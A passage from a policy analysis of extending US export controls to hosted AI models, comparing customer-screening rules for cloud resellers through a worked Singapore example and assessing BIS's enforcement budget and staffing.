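Human reviewers can fix many mistakes. Under the original assumptions, the screen flags 10,790 customers, and at two hours per review the company needs about 12 full-time staff. If they clear 90 percent of the legitimate customers and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the restricted ones, the company blocks 999 legitimate customers and 720 restricted ones, a ratio of 1.4. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small one that resells access might not.

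Penalties could instead push companies to refuse legitimate customers. The original screen misses 200 restricted customers. If hosted access fell under ECRA, one violation for each of them would carry a combined maximum civil penalty of about $75 million, even if the company had checked carefully. American export law has no penalty for refusing a legitimate customer, so a cautious company would tighten its screen and accept the lost sales, much as smaller online services left Russia in 2024. A better rule would penalize companies only for failing to run reasonable checks.

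Screening only large rentals gives by far the best ratio of benefit to cost. There are fewer of these customers, a larger share of them are likely to be restricted, and each contract is worth enough to pay for proper research. This supports Egan and Heim's argument for a threshold that exempts ordinary customers.

### One sale under four rules

Suppose Congress has extended export controls to hosted models, and the Singapore customer from the earlier example asks its reseller for 50 accounts. The customer employs 35 Singaporeans, 10 Chinese citizens and 5 Americans. The Chinese company A, which is on the Entity List, owns 30 percent of the customer and 60 percent of a holding company that owns another 25 percent.

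If the controls cover only listed parties, the reseller searches for the customer's name in the US government's combined list of restricted parties, finds nothing and sells the accounts that afternoon. The sale is legal even though A can direct most of the customer's votes, unless the reseller has reason to think A itself will use the accounts.

**50 percent ownership.** The reseller asks for a list of shareholders, which includes A. A's own 30 percent is below the threshold, so the reseller has to find out who owns the holding company. If that company is registered in Singapore, the reseller can buy the details from the public register. If it is registered in the British Virgin Islands, the reseller probably has to rely on whatever documents the customer provides. Once the reseller learns about the 60 percent stake, it counts a total of 55 percent and needs a license. It would have to check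 again whenever shares change hands.

Under a headquarters rule, the reseller has to decide who the customer's ultimate parent is and where that company has its headquarters, whether or not A is on a list. The parent is probably A, so the sale needs a license. If A owned only 40 percent of the holding company, the reseller would have to judge who runs the customer, and a government lawyer might later disagree.

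**Nationality.** Under a rule like the June order, the reseller doesn't need to know who owns the customer. All 50 employees work outside the United States, so all of them need a license, including the Americans. So does every other customer the reseller has in Singapore. If a narrower rule covered only Chinese citizens, the reseller would need to check 50 passports and could sell 40 accounts. A could still get its questions answered by asking one of those 40 employees.

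| Rule | What the reseller must find out | Accounts it can sell without a license | An easy way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing only | The customer's name | 50 | Register another company |
| 50 percent ownership | Every layer of owners | None | A sells 6 percent to a friend |
| Headquarters | The ultimate parent and its head office | Probably none | Move the head office |
| Nationality, all foreigners | Who and where each user is | None | Borrow an American's account |
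| Nationality, Chinese citizens only | Each user's citizenship | 40 | Ask a colleague |

The ownership and headquarters rules come closest to what the government presumably wants, keeping the model from A. They also require the most work from the reseller, which has the least money to do it and loses a sale whenever its checks rule out a customer. If the American developer had to answer for its resellers, as in the 2024 proposal, it would have a reason to demand the ownership papers and check some of them itself. A reseller in China might then have to choose between meeting those demands and complying with China's own countermeasures.

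### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal year 2026, and 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler, 2026). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the head of BIS said his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget request would give the unit 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas.

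For 2027, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the whole agency, including 290 more agents (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). A Senate Appropriations Committee bill would provide $414.2 million. But BIS does not always get the full amount. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, about a tenth of the agency's budget (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*). For 2026, Congress provided $235 million of the $303 million the administration requested (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*).

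The overseas staff has grown since June 2025, when BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), though Kessler's figure of 25 may include other kinds of staff. If all 25 worked only in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, each would watch three or four of the region's 85 large data centers. That would be manageable, but BIS also needs them in other countries and for goods other than AI chips.

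Hosted accounts are far harder to investigate one by one. Anthropic attributed about 25,000 fake accounts in one campaign to Alibaba alone. Each person in BIS's enforcement unit would have to investigate more than 80 of them, most opened under false names. In practice, the companies providing the accounts would have to do this work, and BIS would check that they did it properly, as bank regulators do. That would take fewer people, but they would need different skills from agents who trace shipments.

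BIS also has little experience planning for such a change. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the agency's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that it had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its needs one year at a time. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a large new responsibility and no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The BIS office that handles foreign threats to technology supply chains would be a natural choice to run a cloud identification rule, but Kessler said the office was busy with a rule on connected cars and requested no increase for it.

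Kessler also explained the eighteen-fold rise in penalties that officials like to cite. BIS imposed $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, but 2024 was an unusually quiet year. In 2023, Seagate alone had agreed to pay $300 million.

### Is it worth building?

Egan and Heim make the best argument for identifying customers, which is that good identification would let the government act against a few foreign customers and leave most alone. Nobody can control what the owner of an exported chip does with it, but a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and switch it off at any time. The government would also learn who is training very large models, even if it never refused anyone. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud access because it would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to build its own supply.

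Others put more emphasis on closing the gap. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses the bill because it would stop adversaries from using controlled chips they cannot buy. Gottheimer has made the same argument for the Cloud Security Act.

The sanctions cases support a legal duty more strongly than either argument does. SAP took nine years to act on its auditors' first warning, and Microsoft did not combine its customer records. Both companies had the information and technical means to check, but neither treated it as urgent until the government was involved. Anthropic has made a similar point about distillation, where providers still earn money from customers who break the rules.

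Smith's support matters because a rule would apply to Microsoft, though it would also suit the company fairly well. A large cloud company can afford a compliance department, and a duty to identify and report customers would let Microsoft keep selling to ByteDance, while a duty to refuse them might not. The growth of open-weight models also helps its business, because the people who use them need to rent computers. Smith has also complained that Washington regulates AI without transparent rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Brad Smith*. With a published standard, companies would at least know in advance what the government expects, which they could not learn from Lutnick's June letter.

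The strongest objections to policing access this way are its cost and breadth. Fenwick lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the 2024 proposal was potentially burdensome and so broad that it would cover domain name services and content delivery networks, which help web pages load quickly. According to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), most of the trade group's members are small or medium-sized businesses. The fixed cost of ownership databases and reviewers would be hardest for such businesses to bear, so customers might end up with fewer and larger suppliers.

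Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, because for nearly twenty years they have relied on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. Companies adjust to new rules more easily when officials explain them, but BIS has been doing less of that. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties rise. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (CSIS, 2026) likewise describes a department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry.

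These objections are much stronger against screening every foreign user of a chatbot than against screening the few hundred companies that rent thousands of chips. They are also stronger where a good open-weight substitute exists, because screening then burdens legitimate customers just as much, while restricted customers lose little. Neither objection is very strong against controls on the most capable closed models, if the government can specify those models in advance.

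It would be hard to tell whether such a regime was working. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November chip rule leaves open how officials will measure success, and that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. BIS could publish how many licenses it refuses and how many violations its officers find, but neither would include customers who had switched to a Chinese model.
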